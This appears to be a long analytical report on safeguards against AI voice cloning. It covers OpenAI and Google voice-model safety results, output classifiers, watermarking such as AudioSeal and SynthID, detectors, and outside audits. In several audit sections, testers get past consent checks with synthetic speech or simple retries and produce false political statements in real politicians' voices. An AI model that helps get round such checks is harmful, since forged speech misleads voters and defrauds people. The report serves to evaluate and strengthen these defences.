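| The same request with a description and no name | Sometimes catches it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if the voice drifts far from the preset |
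| False voting date in a preset voice | Sometimes catches it | Misses it | Catches it, given a rule | Misses it |
| Candidate's clone announces her withdrawal | Rarely catches it | Misses it if the prompt omits her name | Misses it | Misses it, because the clone is the approved voice |
| Model slips into the user's own voice | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-4o

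GPT-4o used one neural network to process the user's speech and produce its own, so it could copy a voice from the conversation. OpenAI restricted it to preset voices in two ways. In post-training, every model response used the voice supplied in the system message, the instructions given to the model before the conversation starts. A separate classifier compared the model's speech with the chosen preset while the model was talking, and blocked the output if the voices didn't match.

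The training did not always work. On rare occasions during testing, the model began speaking in a voice like the user's. In one clip that OpenAI published, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to that of the red teamer, a tester whose job is to look for failures. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to very short, often inaudible messages from users who were coughing or in a noisy place such as a car. Refusing requests or filtering names could not have prevented these imitations, because nobody had asked for one.

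OpenAI reported that the classifier caught every deviation in the test, a recall of 1.0, both in English and in a sample of roughly the 20 most widely spoken other languages. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 elsewhere.

The classifier's perfect recall is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI counted only "meaningful" deviations and didn't publish the number of test clips. If there were 300 and the classifier missed none, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. The test included other preset voices, clips in which the model had borrowed a voice from the prompt, and assorted human speech. Speaker-matching software is best at telling one person's voice from another's. OpenAI doesn't mention testing clips in which a preset voice keeps its own timbre but takes on a president's accent and rhythm,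 which is the most likely result when a user asks for an impression.

Precision depends on how common deviations were in the test. If *π* is the share of test conversations with a deviation, *P* the precision and *R* the recall, then the share of normal conversations that set off a false alarm is

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

OpenAI doesn't say what share of its test conversations contained a deviation. If half did, the English figures give a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%. At that rate, if only one in 10,000 real conversations contained a deviation, the classifier would catch 100 deviations in a million conversations and wrongly end about 42,000 others. But if deviations were already that rare in the test conversations, there would be only about four false alarms per million. OpenAI acknowledges that the system ended more non-English conversations than necessary.

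OpenAI found that the refusals GPT-4o had learned in text carried over to speech, with 99% of text answers and 100% of spoken answers judged safe. But it scored only transcripts of the spoken answers, so the result doesn't cover whose voice the model used.

### GPT-Live: a good result without a number

OpenAI released the successor, GPT-Live, in July 2026. It had red teamers attack the models with the surrounding safeguards switched off, first before any safety training and then twice more as it improved the models. OpenAI found the models "policy-compliant by default" in areas including impersonation and voice cloning, so it concentrated on problems such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

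This is better evidence than a test with the safeguards on, because a classifier can hide a model's mistakes. But OpenAI doesn't report how many impressions the testers requested, whose voices they asked for, or how close a voice had to be to count as an impersonation. The system card has two tables of safety scores, one covering six categories of harm and the other eight, and neither includes impersonation. The card shows that GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 on artificial prompts about illicit behaviour and its predecessor 0.63, but nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for imitations of politicians.

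Before any safety training, the models may have complied with the policy because they had learned to stick to their preset voices, or just because they were bad at impressions. If they were bad at impressions, they could start imitating public figures when OpenAI makes the voices more expressive.

At launch, OpenAI described GPT-Live as "designed for conversation, not voice impersonation". ChatGPT offered nine preset voices and had unspecified safeguards against imitating a real person. Two months later, OpenAI opened the model to outside developers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a wider choice of accents, dialects and languages, and control over tone, pace and style through the system prompt. The July result may not hold for this version, because a user can start from a voice more like that of the politician they want to imitate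 and can also request the imitation in the system prompt.

### Google's model cards

Google has published less about impersonation in its model cards for conversational audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) lists six kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent, including hate speech, harassment and bad medical advice, but not impersonation. The card gives results from three capability benchmarks, including a score of 90.8% for making the right function calls, but no safety scores for voice.

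Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) describes voice errors in live translation as a limitation of the product. The voice may change after a long pause, or the system may get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. In a translated debate, one candidate's answer could then come out in another candidate's voice without anyone intending to deceive.

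An approved list of preset voices doesn't suit a translation product that preserves the speaker's voice. According to eWeek's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Gets Major Voice Upgrade*, Google's translation feature keeps the speaker's tone, pacing and pitch, so the output should sound like whoever is talking. A classifier could instead compare the translated voice with the current speaker's. That would catch a switch to someone else's voice, but it wouldn't block a translation in a senator's voice if someone played a video of the senator's speech into the phone. The harm is limited as long as the translation is faithful, because the senator did say roughly what the output says.

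Google has withheld one feature of its video model altogether. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* acknowledges that the model can change what people say in a video and says that Google is restricting this for now. Users can still make an avatar with their own voice, but The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* reports that they first have to record themselves reading a series of numbers aloud. Withholding a feature is more dependable than training a model to refuse, because users can't get around it with clever wording. But it also blocks legitimate edits, such as a candidate fixing a misread line in her own advertisement.

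The most important statistic here would be how often the model produces a recognisable imitation when someone asks for a public figure's voice, but neither OpenAI's two system cards nor Google's two audio cards report it.

### Why it is easier to check for an approved voice

To check that a model is still using its preset voice, a provider needs only one comparison, between the output and that voice. It can generate as many hours of the preset voice as it likes to set the threshold for a match. It doesn't need to know whose voice the model has drifted towards or have recordings of that person, so the check protects a town councillor or a private citizen as well as a president.

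Checking for protected people means comparing the audio with everyone on the list, and in a live conversation the software has to do this again and again. Suppose it checks a ten-minute conversation every two seconds, or 300 times, and each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that an approved-voice check wrongly ends the conversation is

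$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{300}\approx 3\%$$

With 1,000 protected people, the same conversation involves 300,000 comparisons, and a false alarm is practically certain. To get back to 3%, the provider would need an error rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison. It could reduce false alarms by acting only after two alarms in a row, but that would let another two seconds of audio through. It would also help less than it would if errors were independent, because a cough or a passing lorry can spoil several checks at once.

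The approved-voice check works only as long as the provider chooses the voices. Once customers can add their own, the classifier treats each new voice as approved. If someone gets a senator's voice past the consent check, the classifier will allow output that sounds like her and block it only if it drifts from her voice. For clones made from recordings, the approved-voice check is therefore no better than the consent check.

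Designed voices have no consent check. OpenAI lets each organisation save up to 100 of them, charges nothing to create them, and advises customers to change one quality at a time and compare the results. This method works as well for getting closer to a particular broadcaster's voice as it does for designing a help-desk assistant. In Kato's test of designed voices, about one in six matched somebody on a list of roughly 1,100 actors at a loose threshold. If those matches were spread evenly across the list, the chance that any of 100 random voices would match one chosen actor would be only about 1.5%. Someone who refines a description while listening to the target should do much better.

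A provider could compare each designed voice with a list of protected voices once, when the customer creates it. A hundred checks per organisation would be far less work than checking every conversation. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention such a comparison. The check would still miss impressions that depend on how the voice speaks, because the customer sets much of the speaking style later, through the instructions.

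### Refusing to identify speakers

Providers also have a reason to stop their models from recognising voices. If a chatbot could name anyone from a recording, a stalker could use it to identify a stranger, and a government could use it to find out who spoke at a meeting. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, while still letting it name the source of a famous quotation. For example, the model should name Abraham Lincoln when someone reads out "four score and seven years ago", but decline to name a celebrity who says something ordinary.

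OpenAI's tests compared an early version of the model with the released one.

| What the model should do | Early version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to identify the speaker | 83% correct | 98% correct |
| Answer the question about a famous quotation | 70% correct | 83% correct |

The released model still got about one in six of the legitimate questions wrong. That is a small loss in exchange for privacy, since a user can type the quotation into a search engine. The refusal is a bigger problem for someone who receives a suspicious clip of a candidate and wants to know whether it is really her. Even then, an answer from a chatbot could do harm, because a good clone is meant to match the candidate's voice.

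Checking audio for protected voices requires recognizing people by their voices, an ability that OpenAI trained the model not to use. The two policies are compatible if the provider keeps recognition in a separate classifier that sends the safety system only a decision on whether to block the audio. The conversational model then never receives a name it could repeat.

A service's refusal to clone a voice can still reveal information about the speaker. Suppose a reporter has a leaked recording of an unknown man taking a bribe and uploads it to a cloning service. If the service replies that the voice belongs to a protected person, the reporter has learned something that a chatbot would have refused to reveal. The reporter could then upload recordings of other people to gradually work out how reliably a block indicates a protected voice. A provider can make this harder by limiting the number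 of attempts and giving the same vague error for a protected voice, a failed consent check and a bad recording. But vague errors also make it harder for honest customers to work out what went wrong, so the provider needs a support team that can explain a block after confirming who the customer is.

Checking that the audio matches an approved voice avoids most of this conflict, because the software can detect that the speaker isn't the preset without identifying who is speaking.

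### Artists' names in music generators

OpenAI avoided many of the problems of imitating singers by not offering music with GPT-4o. It built filters to detect and block musical output, and in the first limited release of the new voice mode it instructed the model not to sing. A company that sells generated songs can't block music, so the natural first step is to filter prompts for artists' names, which LANDR already bans.

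Artists' names are harder to filter than politicians' names because so many are ordinary words. A filter that blocks Prince, Pink, Seal and Future will also block a children's song about a prince and a seal. Capital letters don't help much, since people often type prompts in lower case. The provider can filter only the style description and not the lyrics. But a user could then paste in the opening lines of a famous song, which may lead the model to produce a voice like that of the singer associated with the song. A lyrics filter could catch exact copies, though probably not close paraphrases.

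Instead of refusing, a service could replace the artist's name with a general description of their genre, era and instruments. This helps users who only want the mood of a record. The description has to be vague, because one that gives a singer's vocal range, accent and characteristic catch in the throat could lead the model to imitate her voice even without her name.

An output check is also harder for songs than for speech. Instruments cover part of the voice, and the same singer may whisper a verse and shout the chorus. Kato found that voice actors were difficult to recognise because they voiced many characters, which suggests that singers who vary their delivery would be too. A music company would probably have to separate the vocals first and use an encoder trained on singing. It would also have to decide how much resemblance is too much in a genre where many singers deliberately sound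 alike.

### Banned for swearing in her own voice

Strict moderation can also block people from using a voice they have every right to use. Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neurone disease, lost her ability to speak and used ElevenLabs to recreate her voice from old recordings. She types what she wants to say, and the software reads it aloud in her cloned voice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025) quotes at length from MIT Technology Review's article on her case.

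Esser typed a message telling someone to "get your arse in gear", and added that she had better put her knickers on too. The next day ElevenLabs warned her about inappropriate language. According to Esser, a human then banned her. When she contacted the company, it apologised and restored her account, but the reason for the ban remained unclear.

Human review doesn't guarantee good judgement. By Esser's account, a person turned a silly warning into a ban, though one case can't show how often this happens. The reviewer may have seen only the flagged words, without knowing that the customer was talking to her own household. A note on the account saying that the voice is a speech aid would have made the mistake much less likely.

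Losing the account was also the wrong penalty for Esser because it took away the use of her old voice, whereas a podcaster could still record with a microphone. When a customer depends on a clone to speak, the provider should keep the account open while it reviews a complaint, unless there is evidence of fraud or a serious threat. It should also drop its rules on swearing for these customers, because adults don't need a software company's permission to swear in their own voices.

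The same applies to politicians who speak through a clone. Jennifer Wexton used hers to address Congress, where members have to talk about massacres, sexual assault and terrorism. A provider may want stricter script moderation for a well-known voice, since a fake in that voice can do more damage, but a filter that blocks those subjects in a politician's voice would stop someone like Wexton from doing her job.

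## Marking and tracing generated speech

Some fakes will get past all these checks, so someone who receives a suspicious recording of a senator may want to know whether AI made it, which company's tool produced it and which customer used the tool. The table compares four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Is it synthetic? | Which tool made it? | Which customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Very probably, if the detector finds one | Often | Only if it carries a code that the provider can look up |
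| Provenance metadata | Yes, if still attached and valid | Yes | Not normally |
| Detector for unmarked speech | Gives a probability | Only if its developers trained it on one tool | No |
| Provider's account logs | Yes, for the provider's own clips | Yes | Identifies the account |

### How AudioSeal marks speech

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe a system called AudioSeal, developed largely at Meta. It has two neural networks. The first, the generator, takes a finished recording *s* and produces a very quiet second waveform *δ* of the same length. The marked clip is the sum of the two:

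$$s_w = s + \delta$$

The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that AudioSeal adds its watermark after generation, so a provider can use it with any speech model. The second network, the detector, estimates the probability that the watermark is present at each sample of a recording, which has 16,000 samples per second.

San Roman and colleagues trained the two networks together on one-second clips from 4,500 hours of speech. In each marked clip, they chose five random points and replaced the next tenth of a second with the original unmarked speech (probability 0.4), silence (0.2) or a different recording (0.2), or left it unchanged (0.2). They also filtered, compressed or sped up clips, or added noise, so that the networks would learn a mark that survives editing.

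The detector then had to find where the mark remained. Its training objective is the average error over all *T* samples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{loc}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\big[y_t\ln p_t+(1-y_t)\ln(1-p_t)\big]$$

Here *p* is the detector's output for a sample, and *y* is 1 if the sample carries the mark and 0 if it doesn't. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of only 0.11 for a marked sample but 2.30 for an unmarked one, so training discourages confident false alarms.

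The easiest way to reduce this error would be to make the watermark loud. To prevent that, a second objective exploits auditory masking, which is people's inability to hear a quiet sound beneath a louder one of similar pitch. The software divides the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows. In each window, it subtracts the loudness of the speech from that of the watermark to get a difference *l*, then combines the differences:

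$$\mathcal{L}_{loud}=\sum_i \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}\,l_i$$

The weighting gives most influence to the windows where the watermark is loudest relative to the speech. If the watermark is 10 units quieter than the speech in one window and 30 units quieter in another, the result is almost exactly −10, so training concentrates on the first window. These two objectives have the largest weights, 10 each. Smaller terms limit the watermark's overall strength, keep the spectrum close to the original, and penalise any difference that another network can learn to detect.

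Listeners rated the quality of the marked speech 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for the originals. The difference is within the test's margin of error.

### Finding the marked words

To judge a whole clip, AudioSeal averages the detector's output and flags the clip if the average is above 0.5. This can miss a short insertion. If a genuine ten-second answer contains one second of cloned speech, the average is only about 0.1.

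AudioSeal can instead apply the threshold to each sample, which shows where the mark begins and ends. When San Roman and colleagues marked one second out of ten, the passage AudioSeal identified and the true one overlapped for 99% of their combined length. WavMark, an earlier system that searches in one-second windows, reached 35%. Precise location matters because a forger may be able to reverse a politician's promise by changing only one word of a real speech.

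The watermark can also carry a 16-bit code, which allows 65,536 values. The generator blends the code into the mark, and the detector has 16 extra outputs, one per bit. The software averages those outputs over the marked passage and picks the closest code on the provider's list.

With 10,000 codes in use, AudioSeal identified the right one for 56.4% of clips, averaged over a range of edits. Among clips in which it detected a mark, it picked the wrong code 11.8% of the time. A provider that gave every customer a code would therefore accuse innocent people fairly often, and a provider with a million customers would have to assign each code to about 15 people. The code is better suited to identifying which version of a model made a clip.

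### What a watermark survives

For each common edit, San Roman and colleagues tested 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips. These are some of the results.

| Edit | Marked clips detected | Unmarked clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 0% |
| Echo | 100% | 0% |
| Removing both low and high frequencies | 100% | 0% |
| Playing 1.25 times faster | 99% | 0% |
| Compression by a neural network | 98% | 1% |
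| White noise | 86% | 4% |
| Removing low frequencies only | 82% | 60% |

The results slightly overstate AudioSeal's accuracy, because the team chose the most accurate threshold separately for each edit. Someone checking a clip from the internet doesn't know whether or how it was edited, so they have to use one threshold for every clip.

A phone call removes low and high frequencies, compresses the speech and may add noise, all at once. The test applied one edit at a time, so the good results for filtering and compression don't show that a mark would survive a robocall. The main set of 14 edits also didn't include playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it again, which is what happens when a voter records a call with a second phone.

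Newer evidence on commercial watermarks is thinner. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports that Google's watermark survives trimming, faster playback and conversion to another file type. He also reports a high detection rate with few false positives in ElevenLabs' own tests, but gives no figures. The best published figure comes from an October 2025 Google DeepMind paper. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, a version of SynthID for partners detected 99.72% of marks after the most damaging edits, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That test used images, so a newsroom can't infer much from it about phone recordings.

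People can also remove watermarks deliberately, which is why San Roman and colleagues advise developers to keep a detector's internal weights private.

### SynthID and Perth

SynthID turns the waveform into a spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. It adds the watermark to the spectrogram and then converts the result back into sound, as Google DeepMind explains. AudioSeal adds its watermark directly to the waveform. Google has published the code for marking text with SynthID, but anyone checking audio must use a detector run by Google or one of its partners.

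Resemble AI, a voice-cloning company, calls its watermark Perth, short for "perceptual threshold". Like AudioSeal, Perth hides the mark beneath louder parts of the speech. The watermark was optional until July 2026, when Resemble AI made it the default.

Resemble also builds its Perth watermark into Chatterbox, its open-weight cloning model, but it can't enforce that default once others control the software. Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBox*, adapted Chatterbox to clone voices in Bangla and released the weights and code without conditions. Whoever runs a model like this decides whether to watermark its speech, whereas the provider makes that decision when SynthID is used in a hosted service.

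### Who adds marks and who can check them

Google marks all speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, its text-to-speech model, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*. By May 2026 it had marked 60,000 years of audio across its products. In October it opened its SynthID Detector, previously limited to testers such as journalists and researchers, to anyone who signs in. The detector highlights the marked segments of an audio file. PPC Land notes that it can find a mark in a video's soundtrack but none in the pictures. One would expect that result if someone had dubbed a cloned voice over real footage of a politician.

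The detector covers Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, and Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. It does not cover Microsoft or xAI, so a negative result does not rule out either company's voice service. Google also sets daily limits and forbids automated bulk checks, so the site is useful to a reporter checking one clip but not to a social network checking millions.

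OpenAI's mark covers supported audio from both ChatGPT Voice and its API. The company offers a public checking tool and an API for organisations that want to build checks into their own software, but both find only OpenAI's signals. OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives a limit of 60 seconds per audio file, so someone checking a full campaign speech through this API would have to split it.

ElevenLabs began watermarking much later than its size would suggest. The company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* states that no audio it generated before June 2026 carries a watermark, so the fake Biden call has none. ElevenLabs started with free users' text-to-speech and planned to extend watermarking to all subscription tiers and products during July. Speech from other companies' models that it offers on its site generally still has no watermark.

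Anyone with an ElevenLabs account can use its detector for free, but other companies' tools can't read the watermark, even though ElevenLabs announced that it was adopting Google's SynthID and Google has named it as a partner. ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* said that Google's tools could not "yet" detect its SynthID marks. The company's newer help pages refer only to "watermarking". A clip can therefore go undetected by Google's tools and still carry a mark that ElevenLabs would recognise.

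Speechify's check requires no account. Speechify's *API* attributes this to California's AI Transparency Act, which requires a detection tool that the public can use without visiting a website. This arrangement is the most convenient for newsrooms because they could send one clip to every company's detector at once. For now, reporters have to know which sites to try and visit each one.

### Provenance metadata

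Metadata can hold much more information than a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A C2PA record can include the company that issued it, the model and the time of generation. The company signs the record cryptographically so that software can detect changes to it.

The C2PA record is also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that uploading a file or changing its format can remove it. Someone listening to a phone call never receives a file, so they have no record to check. OpenAI checks images for both C2PA records and SynthID, but audio only for SynthID.

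ElevenLabs also uses C2PA and hopes to combine the two methods. The watermark would help software find a clip's missing record and reattach it. This would be useful when a clip has passed through several messaging apps, if the company still has the record and the watermark has survived.

Unlike watermarks on AI speech, metadata can help show that a recording is genuine. A campaign could digitally sign the original audio of every speech its candidate gives. If someone accused the candidate of faking a recording, or the candidate dismissed an embarrassing one as AI, a reporter could check the signature. A missing signature would prove little, because the campaign usually doesn't make the most embarrassing recordings itself.

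### Detectors for unmarked speech

Some software looks for traces of synthesis instead of a mark, so it can in principle catch clips from tools that add none. But real speech can pick up similar traces. San Roman and colleagues tested a classifier trained to recognise speech from Voicebox, a Meta model. It perfectly separated generated clips from untouched recordings. When they put the real recordings through a vocoder, which rebuilds sound from a spectrogram, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, and it wrongly flagged 11% to 19% of the real speech.

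The same thing could happen to a genuine recording of a senator that a broadcaster has cleaned up with a neural noise remover. Watermarks can mislead detectors too. Resemble AI describes a June 2026 paper, co-written by its researcher Nicolas Müller, which found that a detector can learn to treat a watermark as the sign of a fake. It may then miss an unmarked fake or flag a real voice. The remedy is to train the detector on watermarked speech, both real and fake. Any team that can add watermarks to its training data could catch this problem, although Resemble says that only a company that builds both the watermark and the detector can.

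ElevenLabs' older classifier estimates whether a clip came from ElevenLabs. The company's *Audio detector* reports that the classifier has 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified files. If half the test clips came from ElevenLabs, those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. At those rates, if a newsroom checked 10,000 clips and 100 were from ElevenLabs, the classifier would flag 80 of those and about 80 others, so about half its flags would be wrong.

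The company's newer detector looks for a watermark first and runs the classifier if it finds none. A positive result can come from either. Before publishing, a journalist should find out which one produced it, since a watermark is much stronger evidence than a match from the classifier.

### What a missing watermark shows

Suppose a newsroom thinks a clip of a candidate is equally likely to be real or fake. Assume that 60% of such fakes come from tools that don't add a mark. The detector finds the mark in 90% of the other fakes after ordinary handling, and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of real recordings.

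The newsroom finds no mark. That would happen with 64% of fakes, because the detector catches only 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of them, and with 99.9% of real recordings. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fake}\mid\text{no mark})=\frac{0.5\times0.64}{0.5\times0.64+0.5\times0.999}\approx 39\%$$

Because the newsroom found no mark, the chance that the clip is fake fell from 50% to 39%, which is hardly enough to broadcast it as genuine. Under the same assumptions, finding a mark would have raised the chance to 99.7%.

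The next table varies the assumptions. The lower detection rate might apply to a clip recorded from a phone call.

| Share of fakes made with tools that mark | Chance of a fake if the detector finds 90% of marks | If it finds 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 49% |
| 40% | 39% | 44% |
| 90% | 16% | 36% |

These shares are invented, and the true share of marked clips is hard to estimate. It is probably lower for political fakes than for AI speech in general, since someone who plans to deceive voters can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. Wider adoption of watermarks, which EU law now encourages, may therefore strengthen a clean result as evidence that a clip is real by less than the total number of marked clips suggests. The newsroom's share also depends on which detectors it has tried. If it uses only Google's, a marked clip from ElevenLabs counts as unmarked.

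A mark is strong evidence that AI generated or edited part of a recording, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive. Jennifer Wexton's authorised clone could carry the same mark as a fake, and so could an honest translation of a speech, since Google marks the output of its live translator. A reporter who finds a mark still has to ask the politician's office whether it approved the clip and whether the politician said those things.

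### Finding the customer

Public detectors aren't designed to identify the person who made a clip. OpenAI tells users not to infer an account or individual creator from a result. To identify that person, an investigator needs the provider's logs, which may record the account, voice, script and time of each request. Fletcher says ElevenLabs had already designed its systems to trace audio back to a user before it adopted the watermark.

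ElevenLabs doesn't explain how it traces a clip. It could transcribe the clip and search recent scripts for the same sentences. If a fake withdrawal speech appeared at noon, staff could search that morning's requests for its words and compare the stored audio with the clip. This could work even if a phone line had destroyed the watermark. It would be harder with live voice conversion, which has no script, or with a clip assembled from several requests.

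Fletcher says that each ElevenLabs file has its own pattern. This mark could in principle speed up the search by leading directly to a log entry, but he doesn't say whether the company uses it that way.

Logs only help if the provider keeps them, but a complete log for a customer like Joyce Esser, who speaks through a clone at home, would be a transcript of her private conversations. A provider could store a short digital fingerprint of each clip with the account number, and delete the script after a few weeks. That would make edited clips harder to trace, but for most customers the added privacy is probably worth that drawback.

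Reporters have to persuade the provider to search these logs, and police may need a court order. Even a perfect match identifies only an account, which may be shared, stolen or in a contractor's name. In the Biden case, a log might have led to the magician but not to the consultant who hired him.

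## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Most public information about these safeguards comes from the companies that run them. A few outside groups have tested them by opening ordinary accounts and trying to clone the voices of people who hadn't agreed. The safeguards mostly did poorly, but the tests were small, and the most detailed one dates from May 2024.

### The 2024 test of politicians' voices

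The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, picked the six public voice-cloning tools with the most visits from web searches. Its researchers chose eight politicians: Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from the US, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer from the UK, and Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton from the EU. They cut one public video of each politician to about two minutes and tried to make every voice read five false statements. In four, the politician admitted to memory loss, misuse of campaign funds, a rigged count or lying to voters. In the fifth, the politician told people to stay at home because of bomb threats.

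Each of the six tools went through 40 tests, for a total of 240. A clip counted as convincing if at least two researchers agreed that it could mislead people.

| Tool | Convincing | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| All six | 193 (80%) | 25 (10%) | 22 (9%) |

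Descript, Invideo AI and Veed asked for a recording of a set statement, but the researchers got past this check with synthetic speech. Invideo AI also refused to generate the bomb-threat statement in two of the politicians' voices, but accepted the same requests on a second try.

Invideo AI also expands a short prompt into a full script by default, which is another weakness because a filter that checks only the customer's prompt would miss anything the tool adds. It turned the bomb-threat sentence into a one-minute video in which Biden's clone urged people not to vote.

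Written rules made no visible difference. Neither Veed nor PlayHT blocked any clips. Veed had some of the strictest rules, including a ban on using its speech feature for statements about politics, while PlayHT had no explicit rules on impersonation, misleading content or elections.

Veed looks better than PlayHT in the table only because 13 of Veed's clips sounded wrong. Those clips still count as safeguard failures, because the tool accepted the politician's voice and the false statement and delivered the audio. The next version of the model, or a cleaner recording, may fix the sound. Counting every delivered clip, 215 of the 240 attempts (90%) got past the safeguards, and only ElevenLabs stopped any.

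### Why 35% is the wrong figure for ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs produced convincing clips in 14 of 40 tests, or 35%. But its results split cleanly by where the politicians came from.

| Politicians | Voices | Tests | Blocked | Convincing | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| EU | 3 | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

The convincing rate was 0% for one group and 93% for the other, so the 35% average doesn't describe either group. That average depends on how many the researchers chose from each group. With four from each, the same safeguard would have scored about 47%.

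Forty tests also sounds like more evidence than it is. ElevenLabs compares the uploaded recording with its list of protected voices before there is any script, so the five statements for one politician pass or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number per voice, and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same voice. If results for the same voice were unrelated, *ρ* would be 0 and all 40 tests would count as independent. For blocking at ElevenLabs, *ρ* was 1, which gives 40 ÷ 5 = 8 independent tests. In effect, the researchers learned that ElevenLabs blocked five of the eight voices and missed three.

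Those eight were also among the best-known politicians in the world, so a company's block on cloning Trump's voice is weak evidence that it would recognise a state senator's.

### Consumer Reports and the voice of a private person

For a March 2025 assessment, Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone one employee's voice from publicly available audio, using ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo, Descript and Resemble AI. The first four asked the researchers only to declare that they had the right to use the voice.

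Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports noted that synthetic speech could defeat this check. Resemble AI required users to record audio live for their first clone. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the researchers got around this with existing audio, but the clone was not "compelling". The attempt again failed on quality, which a better recording might have fixed.

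Accounts of the Resemble check differ. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee, in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, that both Descript and Resemble made customers speak a specific phrase. NBC Miami mentions only that Resemble required a live recording. If NBC's description is right, Resemble's check was considerably weaker than Descript's, since a set phrase at least rules out most old recordings. NBC Miami also counts five of the six products as easy to bypass, whereas Consumer Reports criticised four for lacking basic steps.

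ElevenLabs came out best in the 2024 test and among the worst in this one. Both results are fair, because a protected-voice list doesn't protect an employee whose voice isn't on it. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs replied by pointing to its no-go voices, but that doesn't answer a complaint about private people. Consumer Reports recommended that companies block clones of celebrities and politicians, but its test used only one employee's voice, so it couldn't show which companies already did.

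Brookman explains that Consumer Reports deliberately chose companies with a range of practices. So "four of six" is also not an estimate of how much of the industry relies on a customer's word. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the small sample and some companies' failure to reply among the study's other limits.

### What has changed since

In June 2024, a month after the politicians' test, reporters tried eight tools for Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*. Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, seemed to confirm permission properly. It has no self-service cloning and requires a signed agreement for each voice.

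Veed told the reporters that it had recently started to block well-known politicians and celebrities automatically. If that works, its 27 convincing clips from May no longer reflect what the product allows, but the company's statement is not a test result. Veed's co-founder, Sabba Keynejad, also argued that using a clone from one tool to get past another's check was "an unrealistic use case", since anyone who could do it would already have the fake voice. He has a point if both tools make equally good audio, because the extra harm is then small. But someone with a crude clone from a free tool might want a better one, or a tool that also makes video.

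Some of the tested products are now mainly of historical interest. Coqui, which built one of the eight tools, VoCloner, appeared to be closing when Proof News wrote about it, and Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025. PlayHT did not obviously improve after its 40 failures. TechRadar's *I cloned my voice in seconds using a free AI app* found ready-made voices of President Trump and Elon Musk in a PlayHT app.

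The most recent published test was of Speechify. For the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), law students at UCLA opened free and paid accounts, cloned the voices of a private person and Biden, and had the Biden clone read the text of the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify made them tick a box confirming that the voice didn't belong to a celebrity or political figure, but still accepted Biden's. The students also submitted scripts from known scams, including a fake tax demand and a grandchild begging for bail money, and no filter blocked them.

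The complaint is an advocacy document and doesn't say how many cloning attempts failed, so it can't provide a failure rate for the safeguards. But Biden would be on almost any list of protected voices, and one successful clone is enough to show that Speechify had no dependable block on his.

Eight weeks after the complaint, Speechify began to require a fresh spoken phrase from customers who clone voices through its API. The students had used its website, so a retest should cover both the website and the API. The phrase check is also separate from a block on public figures, so Speechify could pass a retest of consent while still having no list of people whose voices it blocks.

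### Who and what to test

Neither the campaigners nor Consumer Reports measured how often a tool refuses legitimate users. A company could have scored perfectly on both tests by refusing every upload. A better audit would include volunteers who clone their own voices, preferably some who sound like a famous person, and would count each refusal against the company.

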